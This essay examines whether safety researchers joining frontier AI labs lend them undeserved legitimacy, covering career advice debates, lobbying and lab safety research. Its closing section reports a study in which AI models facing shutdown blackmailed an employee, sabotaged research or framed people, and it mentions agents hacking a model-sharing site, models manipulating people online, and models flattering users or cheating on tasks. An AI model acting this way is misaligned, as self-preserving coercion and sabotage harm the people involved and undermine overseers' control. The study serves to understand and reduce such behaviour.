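# The safety-washing objection to taking safety jobs at frontier AI labs

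## What is the safety-washing objection, and who makes it?

The safety-washing objection is that people who fear catastrophe from advanced AI should not take safety jobs at the companies building it, because employing respected researchers makes those companies look responsible and so helps them carry on. The objection concerns reputation, so someone can make it while granting that the research is good.

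A frontier lab is a company that builds the most capable general AI models. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers that do good, gives OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI as examples in *What should you do next?* These companies are racing to build more powerful models, each partly because the others are. Most of their staff either do capabilities work, which makes models able to do more, or help sell the results. A smaller group hold safety roles, whose stated purpose is to reduce harm. The safety roles described in 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) include research on alignment (getting a model to do what people intend) and interpretability (working out what happens inside it). Other safety staff write the rules for releasing new systems, or protect a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, from theft.

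Some people who think AI could kill everyone go to work for the companies building it, mainly for the access. 80,000 Hours points out that a safety researcher inside a lab may have stronger models, more computing power and better collaborators than anyone outside, and that someone who designs a safety process works alongside the people who must follow it. They also hope that a careful company at the front of the field could set standards for the rest and warn the world if its own systems become dangerous. Seven OpenAI employees left to found Anthropic in 2021, partly over differences about safety. People concerned about safety still join labs. In late 2025, Carlsmith, a philosopher who had worked since 2019 at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, left to help Anthropic design the character of its model Claude.

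### From greenwashing to safety-washing

Scholl (2022) introduced the term to this debate in *Safetywashing*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where much of the argument about AI risk takes place. Scholl modeled it on greenwashing, in which a company misleadingly presents itself as kinder to the environment than it is. One example was a two-acre butterfly preserve in southern California owned by the oil company Chevron, which reportedly spends little on its upkeep and many millions on television advertisements about it. Another was the hotel sign asking guests to reuse their towels. Scholl guessed that these signs do slightly more good than harm and that some hoteliers put them up in earnest, so the original comparison allowed for washing that does some good and for sincere people taking part in it.

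Scholl's AI example was a start-up that planned to train models to operate every software interface in the world and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". Scholl doubted the claim. The term "safety-washing" was older than Scholl's post. One commenter, jacquesthibs, remembered hearing it often among people working on AI ethics in 2018. But it caught on after the post, and Oliver Habryka, whose organisation runs LessWrong, later wrote that he had used it at least once every week or two over the previous year.

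A similar post followed within months on the Effective Altruism Forum, the discussion site of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. One tactic its author warned about bears directly on lab jobs: a company starts a safety team, features it in the press and gives it little power. A reader there raised a problem with the term that has persisted since. The reader argued that anyone can measure a firm's carbon emissions, but nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety, so people can use the charge of safety-washing to attack those who favour a different approach. The reader's example was a researcher who finds the arguments that AI could cause human extinction flimsy, works on biased or faulty systems instead, and calls that AI safety. It is unclear whether this is safety-washing or only a disagreement about which dangers are real.

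People now use the word for at least three things, and arguments about it go wrong when they slide from one to another.

In its simplest sense, "safety-washing" means publicity about safety without substance. *How the AI safety community can counter safety washing*, an unfinished draft on the same forum, applies the term to the Paris AI summit of February 2025. The French hosts had dropped "safety" from the event's name, and the closing statement gave the subject a single paragraph, under the heading of trust. Here the accused are governments and companies that profess concern for safety without acting on it, and safety researchers are, if anything, the ones harmed.

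Others use "safety-washing" for capabilities work that carries a safety label. In a 2024 paper on benchmarks (standard tests for AI models), Ren and colleagues apply the term to tests that are advertised as measuring safety but whose scores rise and fall with general ability. A lab can then improve its safety score just by building a more capable model. TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, has drawn this criticism because a model that knows more gets more answers right, which is weak evidence of honesty.

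The objection to taking safety jobs is about legitimacy cover. Researchers at a lab do sincere and perhaps valuable work, and their presence leads outsiders to approve of or tolerate the company when they otherwise wouldn't. This can happen without anyone faking anything, so exposing a hollow press release or a mislabelled benchmark does nothing to prevent it.

### Remmelt Ellen's four reasons

In February 2024 Remmelt Ellen, who posts under his first name, turned the idea into career advice. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* (Remmelt, 2024) gives four reasons why a safety researcher should expect to do harm by joining DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic.

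Remmelt began by arguing that engineers keep making models more complex and connecting them to more of the outside world, and that researchers looking for general methods to keep all this safe cannot catch up. He also thinks that safety and capabilities work are entangled. Techniques for inspecting and aligning a model help to turn it into a product, and a researcher who documents a dangerous capability may give somebody the idea of building it. He then argued that competitive pressure has pushed all three labs towards commerce. In his view, managers can order employees onto projects they never signed up for, and long hours among highly paid colleagues weaken independent judgement. He passed on a rumour that Google was making DeepMind's safety researchers spend time on the launch of its Gemini model, but said that he could not confirm it. He raised safety-washing only after these points,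 arguing that looking serious about safety helps a lab to recruit idealistic capabilities researchers, lobby politicians and market its products.

He wrote little else on the point except two mock slogans. One of them, "let's build AI to superalign AI", mocked OpenAI's plan to have AI systems help align more powerful ones. He named no recruit, politician or customer whom a safety team had won over, so the post doesn't show how large the effect is.

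Remmelt's safety-washing argument differs in kind from his others, though. He also argues that safety work fails, backfires or gets diverted, and those arguments would apply even if nobody outside the lab had heard of its safety team. The safety-washing argument is about reputation, and would apply even if the team's work succeeded. So a researcher who thinks Remmelt is far too pessimistic about the science still hasn't answered his argument about reputation.

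Derek Shiller, a reader, asked Remmelt whether it would be better if nobody at these companies worked on safety. Remmelt answered that it depends on the work. He would welcome employees who narrowed what a system is for and who may use it, as engineers do in other industries, but he doubted that the labs' leaders would allow it. If a safety role is close to ceremonial, he would rather the lab not hire for it and tell the public bluntly that it is scaling up recklessly. Shiller replied that it was far from obvious that lab safety research is ceremonial. He thought even a ceremonial post might be useful, since capabilities researchers would probably take the danger more seriously if they ate lunch with someone who was worried. He added that an employee can blow the whistle, which an outsider cannot. Remmelt called whistleblowing the crux for him. If some employees actually did it, he would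 keep some hope that having safety researchers at the labs was good on balance.

Another exchange showed that his case is more about a community's conduct than any one person's. Someone asked him why it would be worse for a committed effective altruist to take such a job than for anyone else. He answered, in a comment under the LessWrong copy of *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, that treating this as an individual decision was too limiting. He argued that if 80,000 Hours and similar organisations stopped recommending the labs and said openly why, a whole community would notice. "I'd rather see less talented sketchy-looking people join the AGI labs," he wrote. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is the labs' declared goal.) The remark makes sense only on the reputational argument, since on any other view of safety work a lab is better off with the talented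 candidate.

A commenter on the same page replied that if you turn down the job, someone less skilled and less worried about safety will take it, and the safety-washing will go on, only slightly less effectively. Both can be right, because Remmelt is talking about many people publicly withdrawing their endorsement together, while the commenter is talking about a single vacancy, which is what a person with a job offer faces.

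### The dispute with 80,000 Hours

Remmelt's post also criticized the job board that 80,000 Hours runs. About nine months earlier, he had privately complained to its staff that the board listed positions at OpenAI and Anthropic under AI safety. Some had little visible connection to safety: an IT support engineer, a software engineer to build products, and a "Prompt Engineer and Librarian". On the board, 80,000 Hours said the jobs were "handpicked" to help with the world's most pressing problems and described Anthropic as a safety company, much as Anthropic describes itself. Remmelt guessed that at least half of the board's readers knew little about the labs' history.

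Under the heading "Align-washing", Remmelt asked how 80,000 Hours weighed the good a new hire might do against the lab's use of alignment work, which could help it seem safety-conscious, escape stricter rules and attract more talented idealists. He also quoted Habryka, who had said Anthropic's plan rested on the idea that "we are the good guys" and would therefore handle powerful AI better than others. Habryka said he could judge the character of Anthropic's leaders only marginally better than he could judge that of the leaders of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022. To anyone who didn't trust Anthropic's leaders, he argued, the company was just another entrant in an arms race. Habryka was criticizing a lab, its leadership and the safety community's part in founding such labs, and Remmelt applied that criticism to jobs.

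80,000 Hours took down one of the listings, but Remmelt was dissatisfied and made his complaint public. Benjamin Hilton replied for the organisation the same day. He disagreed that safety research at the labs does net harm, and added that for some readers even a non-safety role at a lab could be the best career step. He referred Remmelt to his own long article for 80,000 Hours, *Should you work at a leading AI lab?*, published in June 2023. He did not address the charge of safety-washing. A LessWrong reader then put the charge to him more precisely, asking whether an organisation known for wanting people to do good lends a lab some of its reputation by recommending it, as in any brand partnership, and if so, whether the benefit of having safety-minded people inside outweighs that harm.

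The practical results were small. Conor Barnes, also of 80,000 Hours, wrote five days later that staff had accidentally removed the links to Hilton's article from the board's company descriptions, and that the links were now back. The prompt engineer's job also came off the board.

80,000 Hours has since made its advice more cautious, for its own reasons. Koehler (2024), in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, explained that events since June 2023 had made the organisation more concerned about these jobs. The rewritten article, which was still on the 80,000 Hours site in September 2026, gives its recommendation as "it's complicated". It counts some risk-reducing roles among the highest-impact jobs anywhere, but advises readers to avoid most others, from building more powerful models to sales and communications, unless they have great trust in the company's leadership. This is much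 stricter than what Hilton told Remmelt. The article's main argument against lab work is that most of it speeds up dangerous technology. The other drawbacks in its summary are stress and the influence of money and social pressure on a person's judgement; it does not list lending the company credibility. A footnote discloses that Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours' largest funder, is married to Anthropic's president, who owns shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

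80,000 Hours now tells frontier-lab staff, with some urgency, that they have "rare expertise and influence that may disappear soon". It cites OpenAI employees whose complaints about the company's political activities drew clarifications and commitments from it. On this view, insiders should use their standing against their employer when necessary, whereas Remmelt thinks the employer is the one using that standing.

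### Does the charge imply bad faith?

Many researchers hear "safety-washing" as an accusation of lying. LessWrong users debated the charge in relation to Anthropic's fellows programme, in which people spend some months on a research project under a mentor. One user warned applicants that two of the six or so papers from a recent round were not mainly about safety. One paper showed that models sometimes do worse on a problem when they reason about it for longer. The other presented a way to train models on tasks for which no human has labelled the answers, which the critic thought was about as helpful to capabilities as research can be. A defender replied that research often leads to unplanned results, and that the world already spends about thirty times as much on capabilities as on safety, so a little spillover makes little difference.

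Someone then called the programme a central example of safety-washing, meaning capabilities work under a safety label, but added that the researchers surely did not intend it. The defender replied that safety-washing requires intent by definition, so an accidental case makes no more sense than accidental first-degree murder. Another user thought this was plainly false of greenwashing, most of which involves no conscious scheme. If a big tobacco company employed scientists to study "cigarette safety", this user argued, everyone would be suspicious of their findings. The user added that billions of dollars are at stake in AI too, so people should be able to raise the same suspicion about a lab's safety research without meeting a special burden of proof.

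A user who knew several of the accused researchers personally found the analogy unfair. The senior people behind these papers had spent years in AI safety before they joined a lab, whereas tobacco scientists did not typically come from a movement formed to protect the public from cigarettes. The user accepted that the researchers might be wrong, or misled by their surroundings, but argued that simple error explained as much as corrupted motives did and required fewer assumptions. The user also argued that if deliberate washing were going on, some true believer would have resigned and said so in public.

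The critic answered that nobody had alleged deliberate washing. The statisticians at the tobacco companies had honest teachers too, and most of them probably found a way to think of their work as honest. The critic added that many of the fellows had not spent years in the safety community, and that the silence of former staff was weak evidence, especially as Anthropic had asked some people to sign agreements not to criticise it. When pressed for a definition, the critic said roughly that work is safety-washing if the employer's financial and reputational interests have skewed it so far that its mistakes tend to favour the company, or that those interests explain the work better than a neutral concern about risk would. The critic admitted that this is hard to judge from outside.

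The claim can at least be tested, because honest mistakes should fall on both sides, while biased ones should tend to favour the employer. No one in the exchange had counted, and two disputed papers are too few to show a bias. The analogy gives a fair reason to read a lab's safety research sceptically, but it is much weaker as a description of the researchers because it ignores why they entered the field.

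A few commenters doubt that sincerity is much protection. MathiasKB, replying to Scholl, described leaving a well-paid job to work on AI policy in the European Parliament, and later realising that he had been choosing whatever looked like a contribution to AI safety, with only a strained account of how it would help. When evhub, a safety researcher at Anthropic, asked in *evhub's Shortform* what the company should do differently, one commenter wrote that joining it was not individually unethical, but believed that companies shape what their employees notice, however hard those employees try to stay honest. The commenter also worried that Anthropic had hired so much of the field's talent. A reader of *How the AI safety community can counter safety washing* saw the problem even in people who had not been hired, and wrote that some in the movement defend the labs because they profit from them,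 or because they have groomed themselves into the sort of person a lab would employ.

Concerns about bias bear on whether a lab's research deserves trust, and on how much blame its researchers deserve if it doesn't. But researchers can give a lab legitimacy cover without being biased, and the employee who would most reassure the public is a scrupulous researcher with an independent reputation and excellent results.

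## Can a lab's safety work do more harm than good by making the lab look safe?

In principle it can. The argument relies on a distinction Remmelt drew in the comments under his 2024 post between actual safety, which is how safe a lab's systems are, and perceived safety, which is how safe outsiders believe they are. A lab needs people to tolerate it, because its staff could leave, its customers could stop buying and regulators could shut it down. It also needs a lot of money. DeepMind, for example, lost $649 million in 2019 and relied on Google to cover the loss. So a lab benefits from work that makes its systems look safer, whether or not the work makes them safer.

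Remmelt thinks safety research at a lab mostly does harm by making the lab look safe. In his account, researchers fix faults that users notice and publish work suggesting that someone will keep later, more powerful systems under control. Most people can't check whether that is true, so they rely on what they read and hear. Recruits, customers and investors become more willing to support the lab, lawmakers become less inclined to restrict it, and it builds bigger models sooner. Actual safety hardly improves, if he is right that safety research can't catch up. He thinks that restricting the labs would work, and that reassuring research makes restrictions less likely.

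Making a lab look safer does harm only when somebody acts on the reassurance, for example when an investor who would otherwise have held back puts money in. Safety work can therefore raise perceived safety more than actual safety without doing net harm. Let A be the direct reduction in risk, P the rise in perceived safety, and k the extra risk that follows from each unit of perceived safety. The work does net harm if k × P is greater than A. Remmelt puts A close to zero, so for him even a small k is enough. Anyone who expects the research to reduce risk needs an estimate of k to judge whether the work does net harm.

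### Owen Cotton-Barratt's doubts

The philosopher Owen Cotton-Barratt first objected that Remmelt's argument seemed to imply labs should spend less on safety. He called this "a pretty galaxy-brained take", meaning too clever to trust, and wanted far more robust arguments before taking it seriously. After Remmelt explained the two kinds of safety, Cotton-Barratt summarized him as claiming that better output from a lab's safety team improves the lab's perceived safety much more than its actual safety, so the effect on perception dominates, and that this effect is currently harmful. Remmelt called this a great summary. Cotton-Barratt agreed that the conclusion seemed to follow from the premise, but he doubted the premise.

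He doubted this partly because he expected more from the research, and from safety-minded people working beside everyone else. He was also unsure that safety work always makes a lab look safer. A team that monitors models' emerging capabilities could, if it did the job well, alarm outsiders in time. Remmelt didn't expect this to work inside a company, because dangerous capabilities are also profitable and can develop without people noticing. Meanwhile, he thought, monitoring would make great marketing, since a lab could boast that its systems might become so capable that it keeps a whole team to watch them.

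Cotton-Barratt also doubted that investors and regulators could tell a first-rate safety team from a poor one. If they can't, a good researcher who turns down a job at a lab does little harm to its image. Remmelt called this a fair argument and said he would think about it. It is probably the most important point in the exchange for someone with a job offer, because it means their decision would mainly affect the safety work itself. It also means that a lab could get most of the legitimacy a safety team provides from any team that publishes, even one whose research achieves very little.

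### What one more hire changes

A harmful team can still contain jobs worth taking. The table illustrates this with invented numbers for an imaginary lab, in percentage points of catastrophe risk. The numbers for individuals already account for whoever would otherwise have filled the job.

| | Risk removed by the work | Risk added by legitimacy cover | Net change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole team of 100 | 1 | 1.5 | +0.5 |
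| One more unknown hire | 0.005 | 0.001 | −0.004 |
| The same person in an outside job | 0.006 | 0 | −0.006 |
| A famous researcher who joins | 0.02 | 0.05 | +0.03 |

An unknown 101st member of the safety team would do good on balance, even though the existing 100 each remove an average of 0.01 points of risk and add 0.015. Outsiders know that the lab has a safety team and perhaps a few names on it, but hardly anyone will notice one more member, so the new hire does very little to make the lab look safe. A candidate who went by the average would miss this and refuse. They should still decline if they can get the outside job, because it does slightly more good.

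Hiring a famous researcher does more to make a lab look safe because more people notice. Journalists report the appointment, executives mention it to lawmakers, and younger researchers take it as a sign that the lab is a respectable place to work. A famous researcher may also do better research, which could outweigh this effect. Joining does more harm than good with the numbers used here, though not with every set of numbers, but someone well known can't treat the effect on the lab's reputation as negligible.

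Now suppose each of the 100 members is much like the unknown hire. Each correctly calculates that the risk would rise by 0.004 points if they left and the others stayed, so they all stay. Yet if they all left together, the risk would fall by half a point, because the lab would lose most of the cover the team gives it only if the team visibly collapsed. A harmful team can therefore continue indefinitely even though each member reasons well.

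In a comment on *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, a 2025 LessWrong post, an Anthropic employee who does capabilities work called the world's approach to AI incredibly reckless. The employee would probably have quit "for decision theory reasons" if large fractions of the staff at other labs had felt the same way, treating the choice as one made on behalf of everyone who reasons alike. The employee stayed because they didn't believe enough people at other labs reasoned that way.

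Richard Ngo, who has worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, thinks people in the field should lean much further towards the collective view. In *What just happened?* (Ngo 2026), he compares marginal arguments for joining a lab to an investor's plan to ride a stock market bubble and sell just before it bursts. The plan could work in theory, but it depends on guessing what others will do, and everyone who tries it makes the bubble bigger. He advises people to assume they are choosing for many more people than themselves, partly because others copy them and they set norms for the field. He says this would make them much less likely to join an unethical organisation in order to limit its harm.

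Ngo admits that his rule is blunt and may leave some good undone. In the imaginary lab, a member who quits on principle makes things slightly worse unless enough others follow. Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped to found modern AI, tried to solve this problem by appealing to many people at once. He addressed his October letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work.

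### Would a mass resignation alarm policymakers?

Nate Soares, who had written a book in favour of a global halt, and Neel Nanda, who works on safety at Google DeepMind, disagreed in 2025 about what lab staff would achieve by leaving together. Like the Anthropic employee, they were commenting on a post in which Bagiński and Buteau urge lab staff who would prefer a ban on AGI to say so in public.

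Soares argued that alignment research is a main excuse for letting the labs continue, which makes the researchers' complicity "a key enabling factor for the race". He thought policymakers would be much more likely to become alarmed if all the researchers resigned together and called the race insane. Several elected officials had told him they noticed that the labs talked about risk but never asked anyone to shut down the whole industry, including themselves.

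Nanda thought a lab could survive even mass resignations by its safety researchers, because what looks like alignment research to a policymaker is "malleable". A large part of the work done on a model after its initial training aims to get it to do what people want, for example by stopping it from flattering users or cheating on its tasks. Most of the people who do this work aren't thinking much about catastrophe and wouldn't quit, so a lab could easily present them to policymakers as its alignment researchers. Nanda granted that mass resignations might matter as whistleblowing, but he wasn't sure how much they would achieve in the political climate of the time.

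If Nanda is right, safety researchers do less to make a lab look safe than Soares thinks, because other staff could do the same. That weakens both the case for resigning and any claim that a researcher who stays can restrain the lab by threatening to withdraw their endorsement.

The closest thing to a test came in 2024, when OpenAI disbanded its superalignment team after both leaders resigned. The team, which worked on controlling much more powerful future systems, had lasted less than a year. Lazzaro (2024), in *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages*, called it a bad look and one of several scandals that had eroded trust in the company. OpenAI still kept competing with other labs. This fits Nanda's expectation only loosely, because there was no joint demand for a halt. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, went straight to Anthropic to do almost the same job.

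Soares's view gained some support in September 2026, when an Anthropic researcher resigned and warned that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported that this had "jolted awake" some lawmakers. If one resignation could do that, a hundred might do more. But key staff who stayed also helped by publicly endorsing the view that AI companies may be racing towards catastrophe, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. The episode shows that policymakers listen to people from inside a lab, which is a reason to have some concerned people there.

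### Does a reputation for safety attract recruits?

No study appears to measure the net effect of a lab's safety team on risk, including its effect on the lab's reputation. There is some evidence about particular groups of outsiders, and the most direct evidence is about recruits.

Lazzaro took Leike's move as a sign that a lab's safety record was starting to matter in a hiring market where some pay packages reportedly reached $10 million. Anthropic, which had presented itself as the more careful company, had gained the most. But Leike was a safety researcher who changed labs to continue the same work. Remmelt worries about people who make models more capable, and we can infer little about them from Leike's move.

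The Anthropic employee who would quit only if others reasoned the same way is a better example. This person saw speeding up AI as a downside of the job and would have preferred progress to be five to ten times slower, but thought the work was justified because it was valuable for Anthropic in particular to have more influence. This is the sort of idealistic capabilities worker Remmelt had in mind. But this is only one comment, and trust in Anthropic's leaders could explain it just as well as respect for its safety team.

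Ngo gives an example from OpenAI of the safety label attracting researchers to a project. By 2021, OpenAI researcher John Schulman was working on WebGPT, which let a language model look things up on the internet. Ngo remembers him presenting it as alignment work, roughly because a model that can check facts will be more honest, and this persuaded several alignment-minded researchers to join. WebGPT became the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, which someone from the team described to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web".

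There is much less evidence on whether a lab's safety work makes it look safe to customers and investors. Remmelt compared the labs with tobacco, drug and oil companies that hid the harms of their products, but that is only an analogy.

### Does it help a lab to weaken regulation?

Anthropic's lobbying in 2026 is the best available test of whether lawmakers' trust in a careful lab leads to weaker rules. On October 16 Politico published a confidential draft bill that the company had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack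 or a model escaping its developer's control. Outside evaluators would examine the labs, which could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result.

In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) finds the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress. Under the draft, evaluators could certify themselves. To stop a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft had no provision for weighing how leaving the model alone would harm the public. The draft would also override some state laws and stop state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. However, Hashim finds it better than the FRONTIER Act on company security and on models that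 escape containment.

Anthropic had long said that leading the field would give it influence in Washington, which it could use to press for adequate rules. Hashim thinks it put its business interests first instead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes a defence by Anthony Cimino, who runs the company's federal affairs team. Cimino said that policymakers had asked what Anthropic's published proposals would look like as a bill, and that the draft didn't contain everything the company wanted. Mowshowitz replied that a company that circulates a bill shows what it would settle for.

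This supports the first half of the worry, since a lab known for safety did propose rules that suited it. It doesn't show whether the lab's reputation made lawmakers more willing to accept them. The reputation seems to have made safety advocates react more strongly. Calvin said the draft made him "viscerally angry", and *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) described a company "long seen as the safety-promoting frontier lab" that was now on the defensive. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic had promised changes within days. A lab that nobody expected to behave well might have drawn less criticism, but this outcry began only after the draft leaked.

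The company has also lobbied for stricter rules than much of its industry wants. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) reports that in February 2026 it gave $20 million to a group backing congressional candidates who favour AI safety rules. A rival group planned to spend $125 million electing candidates who want lighter regulation. The American Bazaar's *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (2026) reports that in June Anthropic asked Congress not to block state AI laws unless it passed a rigorous federal one, and to require independent tests of the most powerful models.

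It is easier to establish that the labs influence legislation than whether they strengthen or weaken it. Sources told Gold in September that a bill planned by Senators Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune was the only AI safety bill with a chance of passing before 2027. Newsquawk (2026) later relayed a report by Punchbowl, a political news outlet, that the three had been close to proposing a bill on advanced AI until disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. Anthropic may have wanted stronger terms or weaker ones. It evidently had access to the senators, but a company of its importance would probably have had that access even if it employed no famous safety researchers.

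### Can safety work make a lab look more dangerous?

Cotton-Barratt's point about monitoring looked more persuasive by late 2026. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) described hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacking Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and cited Anthropic's own account of its models manipulating people online. Neither case made the labs look safe. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reported that Senator Sanders was arranging a closed-door session with outside experts, including one who had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. House Democrats were preparing to set up an AI committee with subpoena power if they won the chamber.

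The attacks themselves presumably caused most of this, and an outside victim could have raised the alarm without a safety team's help. But it is harder for a lab to pass an attack off as a minor fault once investigators have explained what the agents did. When safety staff contribute to that explanation, they make the lab look less safe, and P in the earlier formula becomes negative.

Some cynics think even a company's warning that its product could kill everyone is self-serving, meant to advertise the product's power or to encourage rules that only the largest firms can meet. Alexander (2026) replies in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that experts with no ties to the companies are just as worried, and that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote. This is good evidence that the warnings are sincere, but it doesn't answer Remmelt, because sincere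 warnings can still persuade outsiders that the right people are in charge.

### Did alignment researchers speed up the race?

Ngo argues that the harm has already happened, and that it went well beyond making the labs look safe. He says researchers who thought of themselves as working on alignment helped all three leading labs build better models sooner.

At OpenAI, Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, pushed to build GPT-2 and then GPT-3. One of his main arguments was that alignment research needed language models good enough to discuss human values. He got 10,000 of the most powerful chips of the time for GPT-3. Alignment researchers also developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training steers it towards the ones they prefer. This made models much more pleasant to use. OpenAI's testers preferred the answers of a model trained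 this way to those of a model over 100 times its size.

Geoffrey Irving, another alignment researcher, then moved from OpenAI to DeepMind, which had paid little attention to large language models. Irving persuaded colleagues that they were falling behind, and in 2020 he helped start its first large language model. Anthropic's first paper described its aim as training a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. Ngo points out that there was no such assistant to make safe, so the researchers had to invent one.

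Paul Christiano, who helped develop the feedback method, has defended it. He thinks ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had instead trained it on examples of good conversation. He has also argued that early progress makes later progress slower and less abrupt, because it uses up the easy improvements before the stakes get higher. Ngo answers that OpenAI's own comparison shows how much the feedback method added. He thinks the second argument can excuse speeding up almost anything, since there is always some other bottleneck that might slow progress later. Both sides are guessing what would have happened if these researchers had done something else, and Ngo isn't confident that faster progress has been bad for the world.

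Most of this history supports Remmelt's separate complaint about entanglement, since the researchers sped up the race by building things. Christiano is the main example of reputation playing a role. He had joined OpenAI to work on the same projects as people whose reasons for pursuing them were very different from his. According to Ngo, others took Christiano's thoughtfulness and his successful predictions about AI as evidence that the company's whole strategy was sound. Ngo looked for public criticism of OpenAI from Christiano's time there and found only an endorsement of its safety team.

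## What can safety researchers achieve inside a lab?

Remmelt's argument depends on lab safety research achieving very little. But most people who take these jobs think their research will make the lab's models safer and that, as employees, they will have some say in what the lab does.

### The case for doing the research at a lab

A researcher about to join a frontier lab's safety team wrote on LessWrong that some experiments, such as training a model to misbehave in order to study it, benefit greatly from a lab's computing power and unreleased models. The researcher also thought that results reach the people who train the model more directly from inside a lab. An outsider has to hope that somebody at the company reads the paper, believes it and finds time to act on it, whereas an employee has managers whose job includes persuading those people. This matters more if very powerful AI is only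 a few years away.

Rohin Shah, who heads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast in December 2025 that company safety teams are "probably the biggest force" in the technical work that gets done to make AI safe.

Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, had told Wiblin a few months earlier that some ways of reducing risk are open only to a company at the frontier. Such a company can develop safety measures cheap enough that competitors copy them, and it can study the most powerful models and publish what it finds. It can also recruit better people by behaving responsibly, which pushes other labs to improve. Karnofsky has a large financial stake in Anthropic through his wife, its president. Remmelt makes a similar point about recruitment, but Karnofsky counts it as a benefit, because the two disagree about whether it is good for a careful lab to grow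 stronger.

The LessWrong researcher also listed drawbacks. Far more people want these jobs than the labs can hire, so the next candidate may be nearly as good. Most new hires speed up a project somebody else chose. And most promising lines of safety research began outside the labs, and the labs adopted them later.

### Joe Rogero's case for always refusing

Several promising software engineers have asked Joe Rogero whether they should work at a frontier lab, and he always says no. In a 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, he argued that labs mainly produce research that hastens the arrival of AI nobody knows how to control, and that their safety work ends up contributing to this. For example, training on human feedback made chatbots marketable, and engineers can try to raise a model's score even on a test for dangerous abilities. Rogero credits Anthropic and DeepMind with landmark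 research, but he thinks that no lab has a workable plan for aligning AI smarter than people, and that one more researcher won't change this.

Most of this is about speeding up AI, not a lab's reputation. Rogero comes close to the idea of legitimacy cover when he says most lab safety work "enables or excuses continued scaling" and warns that researchers can safety-wash without meaning to. But he doesn't try to show how much a lab benefits from the excuse.

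Nanda doesn't mind that safety and capabilities work overlap. He told Wiblin in July 2025 that safety work which does nothing for capabilities is probably bad safety work, because the goal is a model that does what people want, and customers want that too. He still thinks researchers should choose work that helps safety more than it helps general ability. He also wouldn't rely on commercial pressure to get safety work done, because a company in a hurry usually fixes a fault by adding training examples, and he doesn't expect that to work on a model that deceives people.

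Karnofsky argues that AI would advance only slightly more slowly if everyone who considers it very dangerous stayed away from the labs, because plenty of others want to win. Rogero himself says that the most reckless driver sets the pace, meaning that a careful employee can't slow the race from inside. But if he is right, a careful employee who leaves won't slow it much either. This is a better defence of joining now than of what alignment researchers did between 2018 and 2021, when, on Ngo's account, a few of them made a large difference to how soon the race began.

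### Teaching Claude not to blackmail people

A good test of the research argument is a result that went from a lab's safety team into its products. In 2025 Anthropic published a study of how AI models behave in fictional workplace dilemmas. In one, a model with access to a company's email learns that an employee is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Models from across the industry sometimes blackmailed the employee. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of runs, according to *Teaching Claude why*, the company's short account of its later work on the problem.

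In the full technical report, *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) traced the behaviour mainly to a gap in training. Nearly all of Claude's safety training had consisted of conversations in which it could only talk, so it had learned little about how to behave when it could send emails or run programs. They think that in these situations it fell back on what it had learned from the internet and books, including science fiction about hostile machines.

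The researchers then trained copies of a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, on different sets of examples and measured how often each copy blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed a person for a crime.

| Extra training | Size in tokens | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| An AI behaves well in dilemmas like those in the test | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, but the AI also reasons about its values | about 29 million | about 3% |
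| More examples of that kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| A user faces a dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on thousands of examples of good behaviour did little until the examples included good reasons for it. Training on conversations in which an AI gives advice worked as well as training on 28 times as much material modelled on the test, although the AI in those conversations faced no dilemma itself and only talked. The model trained on advice also did best on a separate, broader check for misbehaviour, so it had probably learned more than how to pass one test. In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and the model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Carlsmith joined Anthropic to help write this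 kind of document, so he can fairly directly affect how its models act.

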